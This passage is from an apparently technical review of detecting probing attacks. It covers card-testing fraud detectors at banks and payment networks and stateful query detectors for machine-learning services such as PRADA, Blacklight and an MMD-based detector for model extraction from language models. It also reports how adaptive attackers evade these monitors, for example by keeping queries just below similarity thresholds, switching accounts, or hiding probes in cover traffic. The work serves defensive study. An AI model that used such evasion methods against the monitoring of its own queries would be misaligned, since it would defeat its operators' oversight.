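The oldest method is the velocity rule, which counts events that share some feature within a set period and acts when the count reaches a limit. Visa's guide recommends counting by network address, device and email address. Its example is showing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated scripts, after five authorisations from one address or one card.

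In the charity's log, a limit of five per card never takes effect, because each card appears only twice. A limit of five per device takes effect at authorisation 5, a minute after the tester finds a working card. Lowering the device limit to three would stop the tester in time, but it would also stop the honest donor on the third try. The charity can also follow Visa's suggestions to watch for many approvals or declines within one range of card numbers, since testers often work through a single bank's cards, and for payments that the sender reverses immediately after approval.

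Velocity rules are cheap, and staff can explain them to an angry customer, but each rule needs many events with something in common. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) reports that testers now spread their attempts across merchants worldwide, slowly enough to stay under each merchant's limits. If the tester had sent the eight authorisations to eight shops from eight devices, no shop would have counted more than one.

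### Aggregated features

A bank can calculate many summaries of recent activity for each payment and give them all to a model trained on past frauds, instead of comparing one count with one limit. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* lists typical summaries for bank transfers, including the number, total, mean and spread of a customer's payments over the last hour, day, week and month, how far this amount is from the customer's usual one, and whether the customer has ever paid this recipient or used this network address. The model is often a random forest, a collection of decision trees that are each trained on a different random part of the data and vote on the answer.

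At authorisation 4, the tester's device and the honest donor's have each sent four authorisations on two cards within an hour, and the bank has declined the first three from each. The only summary here that separates them is the mean amount, $1 for the tester and $20 for the donor, and the model has to learn from past cases how much weight to give that difference. By authorisation 6 the tester has used a third card and the honest donor has left, so their summaries differ more. But the summaries discard the order of events, as the naive Bayes profile of Unix users does.

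Such summaries help a great deal in ordinary fraud detection. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) cites an earlier study in which a random forest detected 28% more fraudulent transactions with aggregated features than without them. *FraudTransformer* (2025) describes tree models with hand-made behavioural features as strong baselines that also make predictions quickly.

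### Comparison with a peer group

When a customer has too little history to be useful, fraud teams can use peer-group analysis, which compares an account with others that have behaved similarly. Bolton and Hand proposed it for card fraud in 2001, and the same idea works for merchants. Suppose banks decline 10% of donations at charities of a similar size. If declines were independent, a charity would see seven or more in a run of eight donations less than once in a million times. Honest retries cluster, so the true probability is higher, but seven out of eight would still stand out. The comparison also helps prevent false alarms. If a large bank's systems fail, declines will rise at all the similar charities together, so no single charity will look unusual.

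*Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) tested Banksealer, which ranks an Italian bank's payments by risk. Banksealer keeps a profile of each customer and groups customers with similar payments. The researchers staged frauds with help from the bank's experts and added them to real transfers. Reviewing the riskiest 1% of payments found 81% of a mixed set of frauds when the system used individual profiles, and 74% when it used one model of normal behaviour for the whole bank. The false-positive rates were 0.2% and 0.3% of payments, respectively. Including customers with short histories lowered the 81% to 76%, so most of the advantage of individual profiles depended on having enough data.

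The difference was larger for series of small daily payments to accounts in the same country. Individual profiles found 35% to 41% of these, and the bank-wide model found 7% to 17%. Both flagged at least about a fifth of honest payments. A modest transfer is normal for the bank as a whole even if a particular customer has never made one.

### Models that process the whole sequence

The most elaborate methods give a model the payments themselves, in order, either instead of summaries or alongside them. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the payments one at a time and updates a running record of what came before. A transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, compares each payment in the history with the others.

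The order matters at authorisation 5 because the tester, like the lender's prober, carries on after an approval. Suppose that 2% of honest donors and 90% of testers would start on a new card after a successful payment. Authorisation 5 then multiplies the odds of testing by 45. In the worked example of Wald's test, the lender had to supply such probabilities. A sequence model in effect learns them from past traffic, separately for each situation. An office whose staff make five donations through one connection would trigger the velocity rule, but its payments would not show the changing dates or the declines.

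Sequence models mostly do better than aggregated features in comparisons. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) scored models on card payments by the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all detection rates, so that a perfect model scores 1. A random forest with aggregated features scored 0.219 on the current payment alone. Adding four earlier payments raised this to 0.230, and adding two later ones raised it to 0.258. An LSTM that processed the same seven payments in both directions scored 0.403. However, the bank has to wait for the two later payments, and in the charity's log that would be long enough for the tester to start on another card. Aggregated features improved every model and captured different patterns from the sequence models, so a bank gains by using both.

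The 2019 paper on feature engineering mentions that LSTMs improved on a random forest with aggregated features for face-to-face purchases only. *Context-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection* also calls LSTMs promising for card-present payments. Card testing happens mainly online, so these results provide little evidence about how well LSTMs would detect it.

*Multi-Stream Temporal Fusion for Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) reports much larger gains. It measures the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen honest case. Tree models with aggregated features reached 0.74, and every transformer exceeded 0.99. This measure does not account for how common fraud is. The number of false alarms also depended on how the model combined its data. Merging logins, payments and a third type of event into one sequence produced 91,526 false alarms, while a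 transformer that kept the three separate produced 2,417.

Fraud teams must also decide whose sequence the model should process. *TREASURE* (2025), Visa's general-purpose payment model, takes up to 512 of a cardholder's past transactions, which covers more than two years for most people. For card B, that history would end with a failed one-dollar donation and a successful one, but the evidence of testing is in the histories of the device and the merchant. According to FIS, older neural networks have this problem because they learn how a cardholder normally spends, and so miss quick, small attempts across many cards.

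### What Visa and Stripe report

Visa has run a tool against card testing since at least 2019. It says the tool analyses every online payment on its network to find the merchants and card ranges where criminals are guessing card details (Visa, 2019). Visa (2024) put fraud losses from this guessing, known as enumeration, at $1.1 billion a year and said that a third of affected accounts suffered fraud within five days of the criminal obtaining their details. It also introduced a model, trained on more than 15 billion transactions, that scores each online payment for enumeration risk within 20 milliseconds. The bank that issued the card can use the score when deciding whether to decline the payment.

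Visa says the score cut the false-positive rate by 85% compared with other risk models. Visa doesn't give the starting rate, so the drop could be from 10% to 1.5% or from 1% to 0.15%. It also gives no detection rate.

The figures on how enumeration is changing also come from Visa itself. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) says that enumerated transactions rose by 22% in the second half of 2024 compared with the previous six months, while the number of card numbers involved rose by 8%, or about 13% more attempts per card. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says that losses from enumeration in the second half of 2025 were 16% lower than a year earlier, while the number of distinct attacks Visa blocked rose by 13%. Visa credits its blocking for most of the improvement. It also says that criminals are moving to scams in which victims authorise the payments themselves, and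 that shift could explain some of the fall.

Fraud losses can appear long after an attack, so a year without them doesn't prove that the attack failed. When Visa analysed card data released by two criminal marketplaces, it traced 85% to 93% of the accounts to enumeration at least twelve months earlier.

Testing is hardest to find in a large merchant's traffic. If a shop receives 10,000 authorisations an hour and banks decline 10% of them, the number of declines will vary by about 30 either way from hour to hour by chance, which would hide the charity's seven declines. In 2025 Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, announced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions and said it had raised the detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight". The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a podcast interview,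 gives the rates as 59% before and 97% after, so the 64% is a relative increase. According to the podcast, the model evaluates each payment together with recent activity by the buyer, card, device and merchant, which is context that a cardholder's history lacks.

Neither account gives a false-positive rate or the method Stripe uses to count undetected attacks. Stripe says its earlier models had already reduced card testing by 80% over two years. It also tells merchants that it still uses rate limits and CAPTCHAs alongside its models, so the new model has not replaced these simpler controls.

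### When the fraudster adapts

The fraudsters behind the figures above may have adapted somewhat, but nobody recorded how. Researchers have run controlled tests in which they specify what the attacker knows.

The Banksealer study by Carminati and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how the system scored payments and how each victim usually spent, and who made only frauds that should rank low. Reviewing the 1% of payments ranked riskiest caught 19% to 20% of about 100 such frauds, compared with 70% to 81% of ordinary mixed frauds. The share of disguised frauds caught fell to 5% to 8% when the test included customers with short histories. Reviewing the riskiest 5% caught every fraud against customers with enough history, but it flagged about 6% of honest payments, and only 5% to 8% of the flagged payments were fraudulent.

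The later evasion study by Carminati and colleagues tested six detectors and gave the attacker less information about them. It used two sets of real transfers from one bank, again with staged frauds. In the basic case, the attacker knew nothing about the detector but had an old set of the bank's transactions and one month of each victim's payments, and could make payments from the victim's account. The table shows the results for that attacker, with the range over three attack plans. The first column comes from a separate test on undisguised frauds, so the size of the drop is approximate.

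| Detector | Ordinary frauds detected | Disguised frauds detected | Victims for whom the bank detected the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 37–40% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (another tree method) | 93.6% | 13–20% | 26–69% |
| Mixed system trained on analysts' feedback | 89.7% | 16–46% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 11–15% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
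| Banksealer, with the bank's own settings | 11.5% | 5–25% | 6–26% |

Banksealer's 11.5% is far below the 81% in the 2018 study. The researchers had kept the settings chosen by the bank's analysts, who mainly distrusted payments from abroad. A detector's published rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well it works at the bank that uses it.

The last column matters most for probing. The random forest missed about 60% of individual disguised frauds, but it caught most attackers at some point because they had to make several payments. It detected the attack on 93% of victims when the attacker planned 20 payments for each, 84% when the plan was ten and 68% when it was five. The shorter attacks also used larger amounts, so the number of payments was not the only difference, but the trend is consistent with evidence adding up over a sequence.

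The attacker gained little from knowing how the bank calculated its features. An attacker who knew everything, including the trained model, reduced detection to zero for all six. Even then, the random forest limited the damage, because the attacker had to abandon 61% to 69% of the planned payments to stay hidden, compared with 3% or less against logistic regression. Carminati and colleagues doubt that many criminals could mount even the basic attack, since banks guard their transaction data closely.

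*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that has no past data and can't see the card's history. It knows the general design of the features and the type of model, but not the trained model. It learns from the system's answers through reinforcement learning, trying payments and gradually favouring the kinds that earn a reward, which here is an accepted payment.

On simulated card payments, a random forest and a neural network each detected just over 80% of ordinary frauds. The learning attacker got 80% of its first 300 payments and 97% of its first 4,000 past the neural network. Against the random forest, its success rates were 24% and 28%, not much higher than the 18% of ordinary frauds that the model missed. In these tests, the attacker could control neither the cardholder's history nor that of the shop's terminal. When it could control everything except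 the terminal's history, 53% of 4,000 payments got past the random forest. When it could control every feature, 75% did.

Results on real payments were less reassuring. The data came from European cardholders in 2013, with the meaning of each feature hidden, so the researchers chose at random which features the attacker could not control. Even when the attacker could not control three quarters of the features, 64% to 69% of payments got past the random forest. History features may protect a bank, but how well they do depends on the data.

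The experiment shows how fast an attacker can learn when nobody watches the sequence of attempts. Both detectors judged each payment separately. Nothing linked one attempt to the next or limited how often the attacker could try, and half of the payments in the data were frauds. A success rate of 24% over 300 attempts means about 228 refusals, and in the study's model of a bank, a refusal may also block the card. If those attempts shared a device or a merchant, a simple velocity rule would trigger long before the 300th. Lunghi and colleagues say that frequency limits and other practical obstacles keep the method from being an immediate threat to real systems.

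### Why payments give the defender more than text or images do

Lunghi and colleagues point out that a card fraudster, unlike someone attacking an image classifier, has no separate trial stage, because every query is a payment attempt. Each refusal may also use up one of a limited number of cards. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) adds that attacks designed for images work poorly in banking, where the data must obey strict constraints and the system keeps changing as new payments arrive.

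Attackers lose something of value when a bank blocks a stolen card, but a tester who generates card numbers by the thousand loses little or nothing when one is blocked. According to Visa's guide for merchants, this kind of guessing, known as enumeration, raises processing fees for banks and wastes the merchant's resources, so defenders bear much of the expense.

Identity data gives fraud teams a firmer advantage. Even a one-dollar donation comes with a card number, and often with a name, billing address, email address and device. Testers generally reuse the same name or address, so Visa asks merchants to pass on these identity details after an attack and uses them to connect attacks on different merchants. The content of a prompt or picture includes nothing comparable. But criminals can invent identities, and Stripe describes fraudsters who spread stolen cards over several accounts to stay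 hidden longer.

Several parties also hold records of the same payment. In the example, the charity has all eight attempts and the device behind them. The bank that issued card B has two, a decline and a one-dollar approval. The card network has all the attempts on its cards, and would still have them if the tester had used eight different shops. These records help only if someone combines them, and FIS argues that enumeration succeeds precisely when no single company can see the full pattern. Visa can combine them for payments on its own network. The charity, which may have no fraud team, depends on the other companies handling its payments to act in time.

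## How do detectors for machine-learning services compare one query with the next?

Images sent to a classifier lack the identity details that help to link card payments, so researchers have built stateful detectors that work mainly from the content of the queries. Their designers assume that probing queries resemble each other more than honest queries do, or come from a different source, such as images unlike those the model was trained on. The detectors differ in how they measure resemblance and in whose queries they compare, and almost all were tested on images.

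### Distances between one customer's queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) describe a detector for model extraction that checks whether the distances between a customer's queries follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow one, and they expected distances between honest queries to do the same. But someone copying a model often makes new images by altering old ones by a fixed amount, so the distances cluster at a few values.

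For each new query, PRADA records the distance to the closest earlier query from the same customer that received the same answer. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when the values follow a normal distribution. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold that the operator sets.

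The nine applications from the lender's prober differ only in income, so the distance between two of them is the difference in income. The distances to the closest earlier application with the same answer are 5,000, 2,500, 1,250, 625, 313, 156 and 78, each about half the one before. Their W is about 0.79, below 0.87, the lowest threshold in the published results. But seven values drawn from a normal distribution would give a W that low about 4% of the time. PRADA avoids such false alarms by collecting 100 distances before it runs the test, but this prober finishes after only nine applications.

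Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two models, one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs. They simulated 30 honest customers who each sent 6,000 pictures, and counted a false positive whenever a chunk of 50 queries contained at least one alarm. PRADA produced no false positives on the digits. Two copying attacks that switched from real to generated pictures after 100 queries set off the alarm within 120 to 140 queries. A third attack sent 5,000 random pictures before changing its method, and PRADA detected it after 5,560 queries.

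On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 again produced no false positives, but PRADA missed one attack, which altered its pictures in steps so large that the distances matched those between ordinary photographs. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught this attack after 440 queries, with false positives in 0.1% of chunks. That figure excludes one kind of honest customer, whose car photographs each sign 30 times while driving towards it. Pictures within a series are much closer together than pictures from different series, so their distances do not follow a normal distribution either, and the higher threshold caused many false alarms.

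Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an adaptive attacker who knew everything about the detector, including its threshold, would need about three to ten extra queries for each useful one to keep the distances between queries looking normal. They call this a lower bound because they chose suitable distances without producing pictures to match, and several simple ways of producing such pictures failed.

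Chen and colleagues studied a different attacker, who alters one picture little by little until the classifier mislabels it. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel detects this poorly because a slight rotation changes most of the pixels, so they trained a neural network to turn each picture into 256 numbers, placing altered copies of one picture close together and different pictures far apart. For each new query, the detector calculates the mean distance to the 50 nearest queries in the account's history. If the mean is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its history.

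They ran two standard attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Both attacks always succeeded, because the test counted alarms without stopping the attacker. One took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, and the other took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both set off about one alarm for every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate because the detector cannot raise an alarm until its history holds 50 queries. Attackers who knew about the detector and disguised each picture before sending it still set off at least 100 alarms on average. If attackers lose an account at every alarm, they need at least 100 accounts on average for each successful picture.

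### What a 0.1% false-positive rate does to a busy customer

Chen and colleagues set their 0.1% false-alarm rate by counting how many training pictures the detector would flag if someone sent them all in random order. Their scheme closes an account after a single alarm. If false alarms were independent, it would close about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of the accounts that sent 1,000 honest queries, and almost certainly any account that sent 10,000.

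To keep the risk of a false alarm at 1% over 1,000 queries, the detector could flag only about one honest query in 100,000. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 pictures, too few to set such a threshold by counting how many it flags. Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that a rate below 0.1% may be necessary in practice, and that some earlier detectors of altered pictures accepted a rate of about 5%.

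The 63% is a rough figure. The rate is lower for small accounts, because a new picture has fewer earlier ones to fall close to. Real customers also send series of similar pictures, as the car does, so some accounts would get many flags and others none.

PRADA's rate is also 0.1%, but it applies to chunks of 50 queries. A customer who sends 1,000 queries produces 20 chunks, so about 2% of such customers would have at least one flagged chunk if the chunks were independent.

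### Matching against everyone's queries

Counting alarms per attack makes sense only if accounts are expensive. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker has as many accounts as necessary, so it compares each query with those of all customers. Full comparisons would be too slow for a service that may receive millions of queries a day, so Blacklight reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 50 short codes.

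Blacklight first coarsely rounds the 3,072 numbers that make up a CIFAR-10 picture, which removes very small changes. It then hashes each of the 3,053 runs of 20 consecutive numbers, turning each run into a code that is the same for identical data and completely different if anything changes. It keeps the 50 codes that come first when sorted by size. Altering one number affects at most 20 runs, so a slightly altered picture keeps nearly all of its codes. Blacklight rejects a new query if more than 25 of its 50 codes match those of an earlier query from any customer. It adds a secret value before hashing so that attackers cannot work out the codes themselves.

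Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers, and it detected all of them. Four of the attacks set off an alarm after two to seven queries on average, and Blacklight rejected at least 95% of their queries. The fifth attack, which moves more slowly, took 19 to 48 queries to detect, and Blacklight rejected 62% to 95% of its queries. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of legitimate test images set off an alarm.

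They also ran the detector of Chen and colleagues on the same attacks. It flagged only 1% to 2% of the queries, which is consistent with one alarm per 51 queries. Attackers who switched to a new account after each alarm succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases. The two studies report similar alarm rates for this detector but reach opposite conclusions about it because they assume different prices for an account.

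Blacklight depends on honest queries rarely being this similar. To support this assumption, Li and colleagues compared consecutive attack queries with 2,000 random pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a large research collection, and found that the attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together. The comparison favors Blacklight, though, because random photographs leave out honest queries that resemble one another, such as the car's images of road signs.

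### Comparing an account with the training data

Someone can copy a model without sending near-duplicates, by collecting thousands of unrelated photographs, sending each one once and training on the answers. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for this case. Its "fundamental assumption" is that honest customers' queries resemble the training data more than a copier's do, because a copier who already had such data would have little reason to steal the model.

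The detector uses the numbers that the model itself calculates from each picture before choosing a class. For every class, it stores the mean and the spread of these numbers over the training pictures. It then keeps a window of each account's latest queries, sorts them by the class that the model assigned, and calculates the same mean and spread for each group. If there were only one number per picture, the distance between the two distributions would be

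(mean of the queries − mean of the training data)² + (spread of the queries − spread of the training data)²

The detector weights each class's distance by that class's share of the window and adds up the weighted distances. A high total indicates that the account is copying the model. New accounts start with a window full of random training pictures so that their first few queries don't set off an alarm.

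The table shows how many of the copiers' queries the detector and PRADA caught when each wrongly flagged 5% of honest queries.

| What the model classifies | What honest customers send | What copiers send | PRADA | Account-aware detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Similar digits | Pictures of clothing | 4.4% | 100% |
| Clothing | Similar clothing | Handwritten digits | 4.8% | 100% |
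| Objects in 10 classes | Similar objects | Objects from 100 other classes | 4.5% | 100% |
| Objects in 100 classes | Similar objects | Objects from 10 other classes | 29.8% | 88.9% |
| Flowers | Similar flowers | Indoor scenes | 82.4% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits from another source | Pictures of clothing | 0% | 92.0% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector that flagged queries at random would catch 5%, so PRADA did no better than chance on three of the models and worse than chance on the digits from another source. Unrelated photographs have none of the artificial spacing that PRADA was built to detect. The account-aware detector did well with windows of 8 to 32 queries, except on the objects in 100 classes, where it needed 256. But this false-positive rate is 50 times what Chen and colleagues allowed.

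Mei and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who had some pictures like the training data and mixed them evenly among the other queries. On the ten-class objects, the attacker had 5,000 such pictures. When the service answered flagged queries with random labels, the attacker's copy was right 26% of the time. A copy trained only on the answers to the 5,000 pictures was right 71% of the time, and the original model 94%. Mixing therefore made the attack worse. The 71% accuracy is still a concern, because an attacker who sent only those pictures would have no reason to fear an alarm.

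### Detectors built after attackers adapted

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, re-tested four published detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. Attack success was near 0% against the best detector, but once attackers adapted, it rose to almost 100% against all four on several datasets. Attackers can learn from a detector's rejections how similar two queries can be without being rejected, then keep their queries just below that level of similarity.

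Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, responded by judging groups of queries instead of pairs. Their detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are more alike than 90% of honest pairs. Each link's weight is the share of hash codes that the two queries have in common. An attack tries small variations of one picture, then moves to a new picture and varies that, so its queries form a large tree, while most honest queries stay unlinked. The detector adds up the weights in each tree, so an attacker who makes each pair of queries less alike still adds to the total. It then applies a statistical test for outliers to the totals, and a neural network examines the shape of the suspicious trees to weed out false alarms.

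The test used six attacks on four image collections, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic. The graph detector flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of honest ones, while Blacklight flagged 71% and 0.77%. The graph detector took about 20 queries to raise an alarm, and Blacklight took about five. Attackers using the adaptive method of 2023 succeeded 4% of the time against the graph detector and 78% of the time against Blacklight. The graph detector's worst results were on the CIFAR-10 pictures, where two attacks succeeded 18% and 20% of the time. Those attacks sometimes needed fewer than ten queries, and the detector only examines trees of more than 15 queries.

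The same study tested the assumption that honest queries are rarely alike by treating each frame from 100 videos of people's faces as an honest query. Blacklight flagged 32% of the frames, compared with a rate below 0.1% in its original test. The graph detector flagged only 0.23%, because the frames formed many small clusters instead of one large tree.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, also try to tell similar honest pictures from an attack, using the order of the model's scores. Frames from a security camera resemble each other, but the model's confidence in its answer varies from frame to frame without a pattern. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the confidence drifts. Their detector first collects at least 15 similar queries, with a looser limit on similarity than Blacklight's and some secret randomness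 in the rounding. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which estimates how probable the observed relation between successive scores would be if their order were random. The detector raises an alarm if this probability is below 2.5%. The operator can run the test even if customers see only the final label, because the operator has the scores.

In the main test, Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among several thousand photographs and camera stills. Both their detector and Blacklight, at its standard settings, flagged over 90% of the attack queries on average. On the larger photographs, 6% of the queries their detector flagged were legitimate, compared with 42% for Blacklight, and most of Blacklight's mistakes were camera stills. They call these figures false-positive rates, but they are shares of flagged queries, not of legitimate ones, so they can't be compared with the 0.23% for video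 frames. They also report that their detector withstood the 2023 adaptive method, because attackers had to distort the pictures so much to avoid a match that the attack failed.

### What changes on a form with ten fields

None of these studies used loan, insurance or payment data. Two unrelated photographs almost never match closely by chance, because each consists of thousands of numbers, but a loan application has only ten answers, and many people give similar ones.

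Suppose the lender groups the answers into bands, and two unrelated applicants fall into the same band on any one field with probability 30%. If the fields were independent, the probability of agreeing on at least nine of the ten would be 10 × 0.3⁹ × 0.7 + 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 7,000. With 10,000 earlier applications on file, a new honest applicant would match 1.4 of them on average, and would have a 76% chance of matching at least one. Income and housing cost tend to rise together, so the true average would probably be higher. A detector that matched nine fields across all customers, as Blacklight matches codes, would flag most honest applicants.

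Comparing exact answers instead of bands would help, because strangers rarely share an exact age, postcode and housing cost, while the prober in the log copies nine answers exactly. But a prober who also changed small details that hardly affect the decision would escape detection, and Blacklight rounds its numbers to remove disguises of that kind. The lender could also compare only applications from the same account, which would exclude strangers, but the prober could then avoid comparison with earlier applications by opening a new account.

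Most of the designs also need more queries than a threshold search takes.

| Design | What it compares a query with | Earliest possible alarm |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | The customer's earlier queries | After about 100 queries |
| Chen and colleagues | The account's earlier queries | After 50 queries |
| Blacklight | Everyone's earlier queries | At the second query |
| Account-aware detector | The training data | No fixed minimum, but training pictures fill the window at first |
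| Graph detector | Everyone's linked queries | After 15 linked queries |
| Lee and colleagues | Everyone's similar queries, in order | After 15 similar queries |

The lender's prober needs nine queries. Lowering the minimum would not make the designs in the last three rows work for the lender, because each relies on an assumption that holds for image services but not for loan applications.

The account-aware detector compares the spread of an account's queries with the spread of the training data. A customer of a picture service may send thousands of different pictures, but a borrower's queries all describe one person. An honest applicant who corrects a form twice has almost as little spread as the prober, so the detector would give both a high score. It might work on a loan broker's account, which sends applications for many people.

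The graph detector links two queries only if they are more alike than 90% of honest pairs. With the 30% figure, they would have to agree on at least five fields. With thousands of applications on file, almost every new application would match an earlier one that closely, so honest applications would form groups far larger than the prober's group of nine.

The order of the scores would not separate the two logs either. If the lender's score rises in step with income, the prober's nine scores swing up and down by smaller and smaller amounts. But with so few scores, the Ljung–Box test on neighbouring scores gives a p-value of about 10%, well above the 2.5% limit. The test also assumes that honest customers do not choose their queries in response to the answers. This is true of a camera, but not of an applicant who adds a forgotten bonus after one refusal and asks for less money after the next,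 raising the score each time.

The published test with queries most like a completed form concerns malicious software. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested three existing approaches on classifiers that describe each Android or Windows program by a list of yes-or-no features, such as which system functions it uses. The approaches were PRADA, the method of Chen and colleagues, and a simple count of the features in which two queries differ. The attackers had the classifier's training data and added features of harmless programs to malicious ones until the classifier accepted them. Averaged over six classifiers, 38% to 70% of the attacks got past the method of Chen and colleagues, 44% to 71% past the simple count and 19% to 62% past PRADA. PRADA also wrongly flagged many harmless programs.

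Similarity between queries was a weak clue in malware detection because an attacker can change many features at once, so successive queries may not be close together. In most cases, 100 queries or fewer were enough for an attack to succeed. Rashid and Such did much better with MalProtect, which combines several measures, including how many features two queries share and how much each one differs from the training data. Counting shared features is useful because a malicious program has to keep the features that make it work, however many harmless ones the attacker adds. MalProtect cut average attack success to between 5% and 13%. Difference from the training data was the most influential measure, and the similarity measures mattered less.

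A prober at the lender also has to keep most answers fixed, but the form has only ten answers, while the malware tests used lists of at least 10,000 features. A borrower's answers are therefore far more likely to match someone else's, and a plausible application does not look like an outlier in the training data. These methods would probably separate probers from customers less well on the form than they did in the malware tests.

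## Do the detectors still work when every query looks realistic?

Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA expecting copiers to mix natural and artificial images. But a copier can send only ordinary photographs or sentences, so that no single query looks strange. An operator who examines only the content can still check whether the queries as a whole resemble what honest customers send.

### Photographs from the internet

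The best-known attack of this kind, Knockoff nets, uses photographs that need not relate to the target's task. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, ran it against five image classifiers. They sent each classifier 100,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a copy on the returned probabilities. The copies classified 53.5% to 94.8% of test pictures correctly, compared with 71.1% to 98.1% for the originals.

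They then built a filter to screen queries before they reach the service. A network already trained on ImageNet converts each picture into numbers, and a logistic regression uses those numbers to separate the target's training pictures from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The filter checks each query on its own, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. The table shows the filter's results when the attacker sent 10,000 other ImageNet photographs.

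| What the model classifies | Attack queries detected | Honest queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eye scans | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| Objects in 10 classes | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% |
| Objects in 256 classes | 63% | 44% |

The results hardly changed when the attacker used OpenImages, a public collection that had played no part in training the filter.

The filter failed on the 256 classes because the attack pictures resembled the honest ones. ImageNet has categories for 42% of those classes but none for the eye scans. At the filter's false-positive rate of 44%, two existing methods for spotting unfamiliar pictures did better on this model, detecting 87% and 88% of the attack queries, but no service could flag 44% of honest queries. At a false-positive rate of 5%, these two and a third method detected between 5% and 13% of attack queries. All these rates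 are per query, so even the 1% rate for eye scans would flag ten of every 1,000 pictures a clinic sends.

Atli and colleagues concluded from this trend that detection would fall to chance against an attacker whose pictures come from the same source as the customers' own. They did not measure this, but it follows from how the filter works, and they consider the limitation inherent in every method that looks for unfamiliar inputs. They also think such an attacker is realistic, since research collections, search engines and data vendors supply material for almost any task. The same pictures also make a better copy, so avoiding detection does not reduce the copy's quality.

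### Comparing a whole window with past traffic

A filter that judges queries one at a time has even less information to use when the queries are text, because people who copy language models often send questions and sentences that any customer might send. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) therefore compares a whole window of queries with reference traffic. A sentence encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for queries with similar meanings. The detector then measures the difference between the two groups of queries using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic for judging whether two samples come from the same source.

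The calculation starts from a similarity score k(x, y), which is 1 for two identical queries and falls towards 0 as their meanings diverge. For a window X and a reference sample Y,

MMD² = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

With m queries in the window and n in the reference sample, the same formula in symbols is

MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

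If both groups come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Queries of a different kind resemble each other more than they resemble the reference, which raises the result.

Suppose half of a service's queries are about cooking and half about travel, and that k is 1 for two queries on the same subject and 0 otherwise. The average similarity within the reference sample is then 0.5. A window of only maths questions has an average similarity of 1 within itself and 0 to the reference, so MMD² is 1 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5. If only 10% of the window is maths and the rest is ordinary, the averages are 0.415 within the window and 0.45 between the two groups, and MMD² is 0.415 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.015. The score falls with the square of the maths share, so a 10% share gives a hundredth of the original score and a 5% share gives one four-hundredth. Cover traffic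 therefore hides probing very effectively.

The detector needs only honest reference traffic to set its threshold. It draws two random samples from this traffic, calculates MMD² between them and repeats this 1,000 times. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the results. The detector then compares each new window with 20 reference samples and raises an alarm if the average MMD² is above the threshold.

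A threshold set this way should produce about 5% false positives, and with a single reference sample per window the rate was 5.3%. Averaging over five or more samples lowered it to about 1% or less, because averaging removes much of the chance variation from the window's score while the threshold still allows for the variation of a single comparison.

### Fourteen pairs of attackers and customers

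Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen combinations, each pairing a source of attack queries with a source of honest queries. The attack queries came from four published methods for copying models and consisted of generated medical questions, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The honest queries came from public data sets that suited the model under attack, such as film reviews for a model that rates reviews, and in the medical case from real chats. For each pair, 80% of the honest queries served as reference traffic and the other 20% supplied the honest test windows. Each window held 1,500 queries.

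The table gives averages over the fourteen pairs. The last five columns show the share of windows detected when probing made up the stated fraction of each window.

| Method | Honest windows flagged | 5% probing | 10% | 25% | 50% | All probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
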